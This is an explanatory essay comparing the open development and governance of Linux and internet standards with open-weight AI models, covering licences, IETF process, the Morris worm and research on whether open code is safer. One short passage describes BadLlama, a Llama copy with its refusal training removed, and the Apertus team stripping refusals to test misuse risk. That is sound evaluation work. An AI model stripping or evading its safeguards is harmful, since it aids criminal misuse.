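# Linux and the internet as models for AI development: effects on safety and accountability

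## Open software, open protocols and open AI models

Linux is the core of an operating system, the program that shares out a computer's processor, memory and devices among other programs. Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, published the first version in 1991, and thousands of programmers have extended it since, many of them employees of competing companies. The internet links separately owned networks that follow a common set of rules for exchanging data. Engineers began working out those rules in 1969, in documents that circulated freely among the people building the network. Both projects grew into infrastructure without a single owner. Linux now runs most of the world's computers, including most phones and web servers, according to *Open-Access AI*, an essay by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) for the legal site Lawfare.

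Companies and researchers who want AI models to be publicly available often cite Linux and the internet as proof that open development works. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared the company's Llama models to Linux and argued that open models could be safer than closed ones. But an AI model is a different kind of thing from an operating system, and "open" now covers several arrangements that do not always go together.

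### Source code, licences and protocols

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C, with names and comments that other programmers can follow. A compiler translates this text into numerical instructions that a processor carries out. Buyers of commercial software usually get only the compiled program. They can run it, but they would struggle to find out why it crashes or to change what it does. Someone with the source code can find the faulty line, correct it and compile the program again, which takes minutes or hours on an ordinary computer. They can also reuse the code in new software. Apple built Darwin, the system underneath macOS and iOS, from the code of two earlier open projects. Nobel and colleagues point out that Apple could do this because it had the source code and not just the compiled programs.

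Even when source code is available, copyright normally bars people from copying or changing it without the owner's permission. A licence gives that permission and sets its terms. An open-source licence gives everyone the freedom to use, study, modify and share the software without asking first. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, lists these four freedoms in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026). Its definition also forbids licences from excluding particular people or purposes. Llama 3.2 failed on both counts, because Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence and prohibited certain uses.

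These permissions made two kinds of cooperation possible. A programmer who improves a project can submit the change, as a patch or "pull request", to the project's maintainers, who decide whether to accept it. Intel and AMD regularly do this for the parts of Linux that support their own chips, and other users of those chips get the benefit free. A programmer who wants to develop the project differently can copy all of it and continue independently. The result is called a fork, and Android is a fork of Linux.

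A protocol, by contrast, is a set of rules for exchanging messages, not a program. The rules specify the format of each message, who sends what first, and what to do when a reply fails to arrive. Anyone can write software that follows the rules and keep its source code secret. Many of the internet's protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body that Harald Alvestrand chaired in the early 2000s. According to *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004), a standard means that if engineers want to do a certain thing, "this is the description of how to do it". The IETF does not compel anyone to use its standards or police how people use them. Companies adopt them so that products from different makers can work together.

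### How data, code and computing power make a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn input text into output. Developers set the weights by training the model, not by choosing each number themselves. They collect a great deal of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and the training code measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the model can produce fluent text and has learned whatever else helped it predict that text, including grammar, facts, some reasoning and the prejudices of the web.

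The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has documented the process in unusual detail. The larger of its two Olmo 3 models has 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the main training run covered about 5.5 trillion tokens and took nine and a half days on 512 specialised chips, then 35 days on 1,024. Shorter stages followed, first on selected material such as mathematics and code, then on long documents. Developers spent the last nine days on post-training, which uses example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for correct solutions to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The whole run took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at two dollars per chip-hour, excluding most of the research behind the training method.

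A model is made from data, code and computing power, and the result is a set of weights. A developer can publish or withhold the data, code and weights separately, and the usual terms for models depend on which of these are published. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, whatever else the developer withholds. An open source AI release includes the weights, the code and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild the model, which is roughly what the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires.

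### Why weights are neither source code nor a compiled program

Model weights superficially resemble a compiled program, in that they are a file of numbers that a computer can run but a person cannot read. Nobel and colleagues compare them to a cake, because nobody can recover the exact ingredients and baking instructions from it, and describe training as a form of compression that permanently discards some of the data.

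Weights are much easier to change than a compiled program, though. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of new examples, can give a general model a speciality or a different manner, and the person doing it doesn't need the original data or any knowledge of what particular weights do. Running or fine-tuning a model also takes far less hardware than training it. The Swiss model family Apertus, from the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, includes a model with 70 billion weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that its continued training used 512 nodes of a supercomputer, while a compressed copy of the finished model fits on one high-end chip. A company or a determined hobbyist can therefore run and modify a model that only a well-funded institution could have made.

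A model's weights remain hard to interpret even when its developer publishes everything. The Apertus team releases its data, training code, recipes and intermediate versions, but Xu and colleagues still write that they "do not claim to understand the internal behavior" of their models. For example, unlike the previous version, Apertus 1.5 sometimes tells users that another company made it, particularly in languages with little training data. If an ordinary program printed the wrong maker's name, a programmer would search the source for the line responsible and correct it. The Apertus team searched its post-training data and found nothing that named another provider as the model's maker. Access to the data narrowed the search, but the team could only conjecture that text written by other companies' models had passed the trait on indirectly.

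A full release lets researchers answer questions they cannot settle from the weights alone. Outside researchers used Olmo 3's data and intermediate versions to show that paraphrased test questions in the training text can inflate a model's scores. *Who gets to understand AI?* (Ai2, 2026) lists this study among several of its kind. The release gave the researchers evidence about how the model came to be, but not a readable account of how it works.

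This leaves some doubt about what the "source code" of a model is. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a meeting of more than 40 specialists convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, leaves the question open. It could be the training data, since the weights come from it, or the weights, since they are what people actually modify. Each answer seems right for some purposes. Someone who wants a different tone of voice will start from the weights, while someone who wants to trace a bias or rebuild the model on a new design needs the data. Software has no such split, because people read, correct and rebuild it from the same text. Basdevant and colleagues add that if some training data turns out to be fraudulent, there is no simple way to remove its influence from the model short of training it again.

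### Three meanings of "open"

People who call Linux open usually mean three things: anyone can get the software; the work is done in public, so outsiders can see, question and contribute changes before they take effect; and a community shares the decisions under known rules. AI developers have mostly adopted the first. James Landay, director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls releasing only a model's weights "open distribution" in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

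Linux's public development process is easy to observe. A developer posts a patch to a mailing list, others criticise it, and if it survives, the maintainer of that part of the system accepts it. Governance is less democratic than the project's reputation suggests. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* says that only Torvalds can merge changes into the main version. In practice he relies on a "chain of trust". In one release he chose 112 of more than 9,500 patches himself and took the rest from maintainers he trusted. The right to fork limits his power, since anyone who loses confidence in him can copy the entire code and develop it separately. The IETF has no equivalent figure. Anyone interested can take part, as an individual and not as a company's delegate, and the group makes decisions by "rough consensus and running code", meaning broad agreement plus experience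 with software that works.

Fully documented AI models are developed less openly than Linux and the internet's protocols. Olmo's data, code and training logs are public, but a team at Ai2 and its partner universities built the model. The Apertus project involved outsiders more. A month before the release of version 1.5, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested it and found faults that the team had missed, though the institutions behind the project still lead it. The public typically sees a company's open-weight model, such as Llama or Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only after the company has finished it.

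| Case | Published product | Public process | Shared governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Yes: all the source code, under an open-source licence | Yes: patches and criticism on public mailing lists | In part: maintainers run their own areas, Torvalds has the last word, anyone may fork |
| Internet standard (IETF) | Yes: the text of the standard; software that follows it may be secret | Yes: public lists, minutes and attendance records | Yes: rough consensus among individuals |
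| Fully documented model (Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5) | Yes: weights, data, code and intermediate versions | In part: a full record on release; outside testers beforehand for Apertus | Little: the institutions behind the project decide |
| Company's open-weight model (Llama, Kimi K3) | In part: weights, usually without the training data | Little or none before release | No: the company decides |
| Closed model | No: access to a service only | No | No: the company decides |

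The two right-hand columns matter for safety because a flaw that outsiders find in a published file gets fixed only if somebody incorporates the correction. Nobel and colleagues argue that pull requests cannot work for a model that is merely open-weight, because a contributor cannot predict what a proposed change will do without studying the training data. That may be too strong, since Basdevant and colleagues already knew of projects that were trying to update models with patches. Pull requests are certainly harder to use for models than for software, where a reviewer can read a ten-line change and judge it.

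### Accidents, misuse and who answers for them

An accident is unintended harm caused by a fault in the model or in how someone set it up. The company OnPrem.ai, one of the outside testers of Apertus, found such a fault in the larger model. After requesting information from another program, the model kept writing and made up the reply. OnPrem.ai traced this to a wrong setting, and the Apertus team corrected it before release. Open-source developers would recognise this kind of success, though it helped that the error was in a configuration that engineers can read and not in the weights.

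Misuse is harm that a person intends. "BadLlama" is a version of Meta's model from which outsiders stripped the safeguards, the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. Someone who uses such a version to plan a crime is satisfied with how it works and will not install a safer one. Xu and colleagues take this for granted. Before release, they remove the refusals from their own candidate models and test how much the result would help, say, a weapon-maker. Public scrutiny can show that a model is open to misuse, but it is much less clear that scrutiny can do anything about copies already in circulation. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report likewise treats malicious use and malfunction as separate categories, and finds misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models.

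Transparency is also different from accountability. Transparency means that outsiders can see what someone did, while accountability means that they can make an identifiable party explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. The IETF is very transparent but, by design, has little accountability. It publishes its discussions and attendance lists, so a reader can find out who argued for a bad rule and why. But Alvestrand's mission statement ends with a standard legal notice in which the contributors and the IETF offer its contents "AS IS" and disclaim all warranties. Customers of a company with a closed model may be able to sue the company but unable to inspect the model.

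Open-source programmers have long held that many eyes make all bugs shallow, meaning that the more people examine the code, the sooner one of them finds a fault and another sees how to fix it. Supporters of open AI, including the many companies that signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), claim that public scrutiny will do for AI models what it did for software. In software, this works only if people can get the product, enough of them examine it, they understand it well enough to locate a fault, someone with authority accepts a correction, and users install it. Publishing a model's weights lets people get the model, but evidence is needed that the other steps happen, for Linux and the internet as much as for AI.

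## How the internet and Linux were built and governed, 1969–2004

### Notes that anyone could write

The internet's public way of working began as a stopgap. In 1968 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ordered equipment for the ARPANET, an experimental network to connect computers at four sites in the western United States. The computers had different operating systems and different numbers of bits in a byte. A contractor would build the devices that carried data between the sites, but nobody had decided what the computers would send each other, so a group of graduate students and junior staff began meeting to work it out. Flanagan's *Fifty Years of RFCs* includes a memoir by one of the students, Steve Crocker, who kept expecting somebody senior to arrive and take charge.

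In March 1969 the group decided to write its discussions down. Crocker worried that the notes would seem to claim an authority the group didn't have, so he labelled them "Request for Comments" (RFC). The rules in *Documentation Conventions* (Crocker, 1969) fill barely a page. Anyone at any site could write a note, even if it was only one sentence or a question with no attempted answer. Crocker explained that he wanted to counter people's tendency to treat written statements as authoritative and their hesitation to publish unpolished ones. When one participant's institution asked to review his notes before he sent them out, Crocker resolved the problem by declaring that the notes were not publications.

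Crocker's early distribution list had only six names, all at ARPA, the contractor or the participating sites. The government sponsored almost everyone on the ARPANET, as Crocker points out in his memoir, so they could share documents openly without needing to sell them to raise money. The RFC series soon had a gatekeeper in Jon Postel, who ran it from 1971 until his death in 1998. He had firm opinions about the technical content and prose of other people's notes, and he acted on them.

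### From draft to standard

The IETF first met in January 1986. Over the following years, RFCs came to conclude discussions more often than they started them. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) set out the steps a proposal had to go through.

Suppose an engineer has designed a better way for mail servers to exchange messages. She posts a description in a public directory as an "Internet-Draft". The draft has no official standing and disappears after six months unless she updates it or the IETF advances it. A working group, which is essentially a mailing list with a chair and occasional meetings, criticises the draft, and she revises it. Once the group is satisfied, it recommends the draft to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, the committee that approves standards. The committee announces a "last call" of at least two weeks, during which anybody can object. If the committee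 approves the draft, the RFC Editor publishes it as a Proposed Standard.

At this stage the proposal may still exist only on paper. Under the 1996 rules, it stayed at this stage for at least six months and advanced only when at least two teams had written separate programs that worked with each other. The requirement covered every optional feature, and the IETF had to delete any feature that two programs had not shown to work. This catches faults that readers of a document can easily miss, where two competent teams interpret the same sentence differently and their programs cannot communicate. Bradner also treats the competing programs as evidence about patents, because if unrelated organisations both obtained the rights they needed, the terms were probably reasonable. Further months of successful use could make the proposal a full Internet Standard. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity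 Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) later removed one of the three stages. The rules go through public review like any other proposal, and in *2026bis update*, Salz and Bradner (2026) were still reporting small wording changes to a replacement for the 1996 text.

The working group's chair has to decide when the group agrees. The motto "rough consensus and running code" comes from David Clark, a network designer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who told an IETF meeting in 1992 that its members rejected "kings, presidents and voting". *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) advises chairs to ask who cannot live with a proposal, and why, because asking whether everyone likes it produces a long list of preferences. For example, someone might object that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y, and the group might answer that it already has plenty of working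 code similar to X, while Y is untested. If the group has really considered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector is still unhappy. The chair doesn't decide by counting heads, because a hundred people repeating an objection the group has already answered add nothing to it, while five people with an unanswered one may be enough to stop a proposal. To discourage voting, chairs sometimes ask each side to hum.

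Resnick wrote this partly to complain that by 2014 many IETF decisions looked just like votes and majorities often ignored minority objections. Some participants also left working groups believing that "consensus" had produced a bad compromise to satisfy everybody's pet peeve. The motto therefore describes the IETF's aim, which its decisions do not always meet.

Anyone who disagrees with a group's decision can appeal it, even if they did not take part in the group. Appeals go from the chair to the director of that technical area, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. Bradner's rules require minutes, mailing list archives and written contributions to be public, and they bar confidential contributions. A company that wants a standard changed must therefore make its case where its competitors can read it.

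All these duties govern how a standard is made, and companies remain free to ignore the result. But the internet's two basic protocols, TCP and IP, spread partly because the Defense Department made them its own standard and required every computer on the ARPANET to switch to them by 1 January 1983. The department had this power over users because it funded the network, and no standards committee has had such power since.

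### What the designers left out

In Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, the goals behind those two protocols appear in order of importance, after the basic aim of connecting existing networks:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail.
2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It accommodates many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
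5. It is cost-effective.
6. People can attach a computer with little effort.
7. The resources used are accountable.

Clark used "accountable" to refer to measuring how much of the network each user uses, as a telephone company meters calls, rather than to making anyone answer for harm. He put accounting last on the list because the designers had a military network in mind, and an army at war cares more about getting equipment working than about keeping detailed records of its use. He thought the designers of a commercial network would have reversed the list.

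The design that served the first goal also made it hard to hold anyone to account in either sense. Two computers exchanging a file need to track which packets, or small blocks of data, have arrived. The designers kept that information in the computers at each end, called hosts, and not in the gateways between them. If a gateway failed, another could take over without losing anything. But a gateway that has no record of an exchange cannot measure it for billing or detect whether a host is behaving properly. In a commentary added in 2013, Clark wrote that the architecture had no approach to misbehaving hosts, and found it odd that his 1988 paper never mentioned security. He also noticed that the internet recovered from errors so well that it hid them. A badly written program only slowed a connection, and the design did not specify who should be told about the fault. When Clark drew up requirements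 for a new network around 2008, he put security first.

### The Morris worm and forged addresses

By 1989 the internet comprised more than 500 networks, and American government agencies sponsored two of the largest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. Most of its users were researchers inclined to trust each other. On the evening of 2 November 1988, somebody released a worm, a program that copied itself from one machine to the next. According to *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989), it collected information about a computer's users and network, used that information and software flaws to break into other computers, and repeated the process from there. One flaw was in a program that answered questions about who was logged in. The program set aside 512 bytes of memory for each question but did not check the question's length, so the worm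 sent a longer one, and the excess overwrote part of the memory and made the computer run the worm's instructions. The worm also guessed passwords. It infected the same machines again and again until they were too busy to do anything else.

The worm reached up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Gateways delivered the worm's packets like any others, and no part of the network malfunctioned.

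University programmers, above all at Berkeley and MIT, took the worm apart, worked out how it spread and circulated fixes, and most sites were rid of it within two days. Some administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them, which also cut them off from the emails explaining what to do. GAO found no permanent damage, but concluded that the worm could have caused a great deal with a few changes to the program. In its testimony to Congress, *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989), GAO blamed weak security at individual sites and the lack of any central point of responsibility for security. Nobody was in charge of the internet, so GAO addressed its recommendations to the President's science adviser.

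The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, had already filled part of the gap by paying for a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks of the attack. Its staff answered a telephone hotline day and night, passed reports of flaws to software makers, and published advisories telling administrators what to fix. CERT could not order anyone to install a correction, but it gave people who had found a problem somewhere to report it, which Clark's design had not. Other countries and companies soon set up similar teams.

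Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. A friend's slip to a newspaper reporter helped identify him. An ordinary criminal court held him accountable for the attack. In 1990 a jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

Forged addresses were harder to deal with. Each packet carries the addresses of its sender and its destination, but in the original design the gateways, now called routers, check only the destination. A computer can therefore send packets with someone else's address as the sender. In September 1996 an attacker used forged addresses to attack Panix, an internet provider in New York. A server that receives a request to open a connection sets aside memory, replies, and waits for a confirmation. The attacker sent a stream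 of requests with false return addresses, so the confirmations never came, and the half-open connections kept real customers from connecting.

Panix could not solve this alone, because the forged packets came from other companies' networks. But a provider knows which addresses it has assigned to its own customers, and can discard any outgoing packet that claims a different one. Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie described this filter in an RFC in 1998, and in 2000 the IETF made a revised version one of its "best current practices". Many providers installed it, but many others did not. They had little incentive to, since a provider that pays for the filter protects other networks from its own customers but remains exposed to forged packets from providers that have not installed it. By contrast, cooperation worked well against the worm partly because every site that removed it benefited immediately.

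### The licence behind Linux

Linus Torvalds's first licence for Linux did not let people charge for copies. In 1992 he replaced it with the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the American programmer and activist Richard Stallman had written for his own free operating system project. Besides granting the usual open-source freedoms, the GPL requires anyone who distributes the program, changed or unchanged, to give recipients the same rights and make the source code available to them.

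Ordinary copyright law makes this condition enforceable. A company may distribute Linux only under the licence, so it infringes copyright if it withholds the source code. In April 2004 a Munich court granted an injunction on these grounds to Harald Welte, who helped write Linux's network-filtering code, against Sitecom, which sold wireless routers containing the code without meeting the GPL's terms. The duty applies only when a company distributes the software, so one that alters Linux and runs it only on its own machines does not have to disclose its changes.

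The GPL reassured companies as well as volunteers. IBM could give its improvements away knowing that a competitor could not build them into a closed product and sell it. The GPL also made the right to fork permanent, since Torvalds could not withdraw code he had already released. Such a right can discipline a project's leaders, as happened in 2004 with XFree86, the software that drew the windows on most Linux desktops. It had a different open-source licence, to which its leaders added a condition about crediting them that many Linux distributors would not accept. Other developers took the last version released under the old terms and continued it as X.Org, and most distributors soon switched. Forking the Linux kernel would be much harder, because the developers would have to maintain millions of lines of code and persuade others to follow. The right to fork therefore offers some protection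 against a leader who alienates most of the community, but very little for one contributor with a grievance.

### A patch on its way into Linux

A programmer in 2004 finds that her network card keeps losing its connection. She traces the fault to the driver, the part of Linux that controls the card, changes five lines, recompiles the kernel and checks that the card works. She then uses a standard tool to compare the old and new files and produce a patch, a short text listing which lines to remove and add, and where. She writes an explanation above the patch and looks up the driver's maintainer in a file that comes with the source code. She emails the patch to the maintainer and a public mailing list as plain text, so that readers can quote a line and write their objection underneath. Somebody replies that her change breaks an older version of the card, so she sends a second attempt.

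The maintainer accepted the patch into his own copy of the kernel and later sent it on with others. Many patches at the time spent a few weeks in an experimental version run by Andrew Morton, Torvalds's chief deputy, where volunteers tried them on hardware that the developers didn't own. Torvalds merged the ones that worked, published several test versions, and then released a numbered kernel. Most users got the correction only after a company such as Red Hat, or a volunteer project such as Debian, had tested the new kernel with the rest of its system and sent out an update.

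The procedure depends on changes being small and their effects mostly local, so that someone who understands network drivers can judge this patch without understanding the whole kernel. The technology publisher O'Reilly argued in 2026 that this modular design mattered as much as the licences. OpenOffice, a set of office programs, was nominally open source, but its parts were so tightly interconnected that it never attracted much of a community. Unix, by contrast, developed through collaboration even though AT&T owned it and licensed it on restrictive terms.

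Linux had no appeals process like the IETF's, and Torvalds did not have to give reasons for his decisions. When he had too many patches to handle, he ignored some, and the developers who had sent them could not tell whether he had rejected them or the email had been lost. Complaints from developers led him to adopt BitKeeper in 2002, a program that kept a history of every change and let him take whole batches from his maintainers. In November 2003, someone broke into a server holding a copy of the source code and inserted two lines that would have given an attacker full control of a machine. The server's managers noticed because the lines matched no entry in the BitKeeper history.

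### The lawsuit and the sign-off rule

Even a complete record of who sent each change does not show that the sender had the right to give it away. In March 2003 the SCO Group, a Utah company that said it owned Unix, sued IBM for a billion dollars, alleging among other things that IBM had put Unix code into Linux. SCO then wrote to about 1,500 large companies, warning that they might be liable just for using Linux. When it showed some of the allegedly copied lines at a conference that August, Linux supporters traced them to code that had been public for years. They could do this because so much of the code's history was open, but it took investigation that the project could hardly repeat for every line.

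In May 2004 Torvalds introduced the Developer's Certificate of Origin. Every contributor had to end a patch with a "Signed-off-by" line giving their name and email address. The signer certifies one of three things: that they wrote the change and have the right to submit it under the project's licence; that it builds on earlier work whose licence allows this; or that they received it from someone who certified one of the first two and have not altered it. Each maintainer who passes the patch along adds another line, so the record shows who handled it.

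Because contributors sign off under the Developer Certificate of Origin, investigators now know whom to ask first if stolen code turns up in Linux. Contributors certify only that they have the right to submit the code, not that it works or is safe, and the project did not verify their identities. SCO's case eventually collapsed after the courts found that another company, Novell, owned the Unix copyrights.

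### Why open-source licences do not restrict use

Contributors who sign off a patch also give up any say over who uses it. The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source Definition in 1998, adapting guidelines that Bruce Perens and other Debian developers had written the year before. Under the definition, a license can't exclude particular purposes, such as business or genetic research.

The Initiative's stated reason was that it wanted companies to join the community, and some authors were offering code "free" to everyone except businesses. A Linux distribution also combines programs by thousands of authors, and if each could ban uses they disapproved of, a hospital or government department would need a lawyer to find out whether it could install the result. Restrictions can also outlive their purpose. In a 1999 essay on the definition, Perens recalled that the University of California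 had barred the South African police from using a circuit-design program. He sympathised with this as a protest against apartheid, but after apartheid ended, some people were still stuck with the old licence and had to put the same ban on their own versions. Perens thought that arguments about whose work deserved support belonged in politics.

These reasons make sense for a mail server or a circuit-design program, where most uses are harmless and a criminal would probably ignore the licence anyway. They depend on the law being able to deal with harmful users after the fact, as it did with Morris. The definition was not written to cover software that itself gives someone a dangerous new ability.

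### Who paid, and who could control users

Companies and governments influenced both projects, even though neither had a single owner. Linux had no big technology company behind it in its first years, when Torvalds was a student at a public university. But in 2000 IBM announced that it would spend a billion dollars on Linux the following year, and from 2003 Torvalds worked on the kernel full time at a laboratory funded by IBM, Intel and other companies. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* contrasts Linux with Meta's Llama on the ground that no big technology company stood behind Linux, which is true only of the early years. Funding Linux did not give companies the power to merge patches, but it paid for many of the people who wrote and reviewed them, so the hardware and features that these companies cared about got more attention.

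This arrangement gave customers a form of accountability. Bob Young, a founder of Red Hat, told O'Reilly that "what we really sell to our customers is control". A bank unhappy with Red Hat's work could hire another firm to maintain the same code, whereas a Microsoft customer had to persuade Microsoft to make changes or switch to different software.

The internet's institutions needed money too. Leslie Daigle, a former chair of the Internet Architecture Board, recalls in Flanagan that by the end of the 1990s the organisations that had lent staff to edit RFCs and run the IETF's office could no longer do so, even though whole industries had come to depend on that work. Contracts replaced the informal arrangements.

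Public funding had also once given the National Science Foundation a say over how people used the network. The foundation paid for the main American backbone from the mid-1980s and restricted it to research and education, barring most commercial traffic. This restriction ended when commercial carriers replaced the backbone in 1995, and each provider then set its own conditions for its customers. A provider can still disconnect a customer who sends spam, but the IETF, which wrote the mail protocol, cannot.

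Torvalds had even less control. Copies of Linux sent him no data, so he had no list of the people running it. He could not recall a copy, and the GPL expressly places no restriction on running the program. He could reject a spammer's patch but could not stop the spammer from using Linux.

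## Whether public code proved safer, 1997–2026

### Linus's law

Torvalds could not control who used Linux, but he gained many people who could look for its faults. In May 1997 the American programmer Eric Raymond told a Linux conference in Germany that this explained much of the project's success. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) likened most commercial software to a cathedral, which a small group builds in private, and Linux to a bazaar. He named his central claim Linus's law, after Torvalds: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

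Raymond reasoned that people use a program and think about it in different ways, so a fault that baffles the author may be obvious to somebody with unusual hardware. He tried the method on fetchmail, a mail program he maintained, and was pleased with the result, although one project run by a believer in the idea is weak evidence. He was also writing about bugs in general, whereas some people who look for security flaws in public code hope to exploit them.

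In 2000 a panel advising the US president reported that open source "may offer potential security advantages", because programmers could check the code for hidden trapdoors and more of them would be looking for bugs. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) cites that report in *Are Open AI Models Safe?* to defend open AI models. He co-chaired the committee that convened the panel and later ran IBM's Linux programme. He regards the safety of open source as a settled question.

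### Anderson's equivalence result

Critics answered that attackers can study public code too. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, proved that under ideal conditions making code public helps attackers and defenders equally. His proof, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, relies on a pattern that engineers had noticed in software testing.

Testers find the most troublesome flaws first, so the flaws that remain are rarer and take longer to find. Suppose a flaw causes ε failures per hour of testing on average. The chance that it survives t hours is then e^(−εt). Large programs have few flaws that show up often and many that hardly ever do, and in Anderson's model the density of flaws at rate ε is about k/ε, where a smaller k means better code at the start. Adding up the failures from all the flaws that survive t hours gives

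∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t

so a program that has had twice as much testing fails half as often.

If k = 1 and people without the source code test a program for t = 1,000 hours, an attacker who also searches blind, without the code, will then find a flaw once every 1,000 hours on average. Suppose that having the source code makes a search four times faster (λ = 4), which is in the middle of the range that Anderson cites for mature software. If only the attacker had the code, he would need 250 hours. If the defenders had also had it throughout testing, their 1,000 hours would have removed as many flaws as 4,000 hours of blind testing, and a blind search would find a flaw once every 4,000 hours. The attacker, searching four times faster, would again find one every 1,000 hours. In general, his success rate is λ × k/(λt) = k/t, which does not depend on λ.

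Anderson's proof that open and closed software are equally safe assumes that a program has many independent flaws, that everybody searches for them at random, and that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. He did not conclude that the two are equally safe in practice. He thought the result was useful because it draws attention to cases where these assumptions fail.

### What upsets the balance

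The assumption about immediate repair fails most badly. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used published flaws that already had patches. Software makers took time to test patches, and customers put off installing them, fearing they would break something that worked. If this delay were the same for open and closed software, it would not affect the comparison between them. But an open project usually publishes its correction before most users have installed it, and anyone reading the change can see where the flaw was. With closed software, an attacker has to compare two compiled versions to find it. Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, argued in 2004 that fixing flaws could do net harm, because patched software becomes only slightly harder to attack while unpatched software becomes trivially easy to attack.

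Secrecy can also cause delays. Anderson's team once gave a company a grace period before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing internally about which department was to blame. Companies were more likely to produce a patch when they knew the flaw would be published. Whether open code leaves users exposed for longer therefore depends on how quickly a particular project releases patches and people install them.

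The number of flaws also matters. Anderson describes a program with a million flaws, each of which shows up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so there is a 99.9% chance that the attacker's flaw is still there. More reviewers help, but far less than Raymond's phrase about "enough eyeballs" implies.

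People also don't search at random. Volunteers tend to look at the parts that interest or annoy them, while an enemy government can pay someone to read the dull parts, such as smartcard drivers. But programmers may write more carefully when they know that strangers will read their work, which would lower k. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported security flaws a year, even though Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. The extra users should have made Windows much more reliable, so he inferred that Linux started from better code or got more useful testing from each user. Reported flaws are a rough measure, though, because they also depend on how hard people look and what they choose to report.

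### Measuring flaws in open code

Direct comparisons between open and closed software are rare because outsiders cannot examine most closed code. In one early attempt, reported by Delio (2004) for Wired, five Stanford researchers found 985 bugs in 5.7 million lines of Linux, or about one per 5,800 lines. That rate was well below the industry average for commercial software. But the researchers used an automated checker, which finds only certain kinds of mistake, and other people had compiled the industry average by other methods, so the comparison is weak evidence that Linux was safer. Some years later, Schryen wrote in *Is open source security a myth* that he knew of no comprehensive study of the difference between open and closed software.

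Researchers have learned more by looking inside open projects. In 2009 Meneely and Williams, of North Carolina State University, tested Linus's law on the kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a version sold to businesses. They found that files changed by nine or more developers before release were 16 times as likely as other files to turn out to contain a security flaw. Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives fuller figures, covering 10,454 files, 557 developers and flaws reported up to February 2010. Of the files changed by nine or more developers, 44.4% had a flaw, compared with 2.9% of the rest. The dissertation reports the same tendency in the programming language PHP and in Wireshark, a tool for analysing network traffic.

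Having too many developers seems to have made files less safe, but other things could explain the pattern. Flawed files had also been changed more than three times as often as the others, and a complicated file that changes often is likely to have both more developers and more mistakes. Meneely and Williams could count only known flaws, and people probably look hardest at important files. They also counted developers who changed a file, whereas Linus's law is mostly about people who read it. One of their findings supports Raymond. Files that two otherwise separate groups had worked on were more likely to have flaws, perhaps because the groups were not checking each other's work. The study does rule out the view that code gets safer whenever more people contribute to it.

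Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured how long security flaws last in 11 open-source projects. They collected 5,914 flaws using a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a CVE number. For each one, they took the lines that the repair had touched and used the project's change history to estimate when a programmer had introduced the flaw. When they checked this method against 1,171 flaws whose origins were known, individual estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely averaged out.

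The average flaw lasted just over four years, and half lasted longer than about three. Averages by project ranged from 2.1 years in Chromium, the browser code behind Google Chrome, to 8.7 in tcpdump, a network tool, with Linux at 4.7 and the encryption library OpenSSL at 7.1. Google pays people to maintain Chromium, which may help, but Chromium's developers also rewrite its code often, which removes any flaws in the code they replace.

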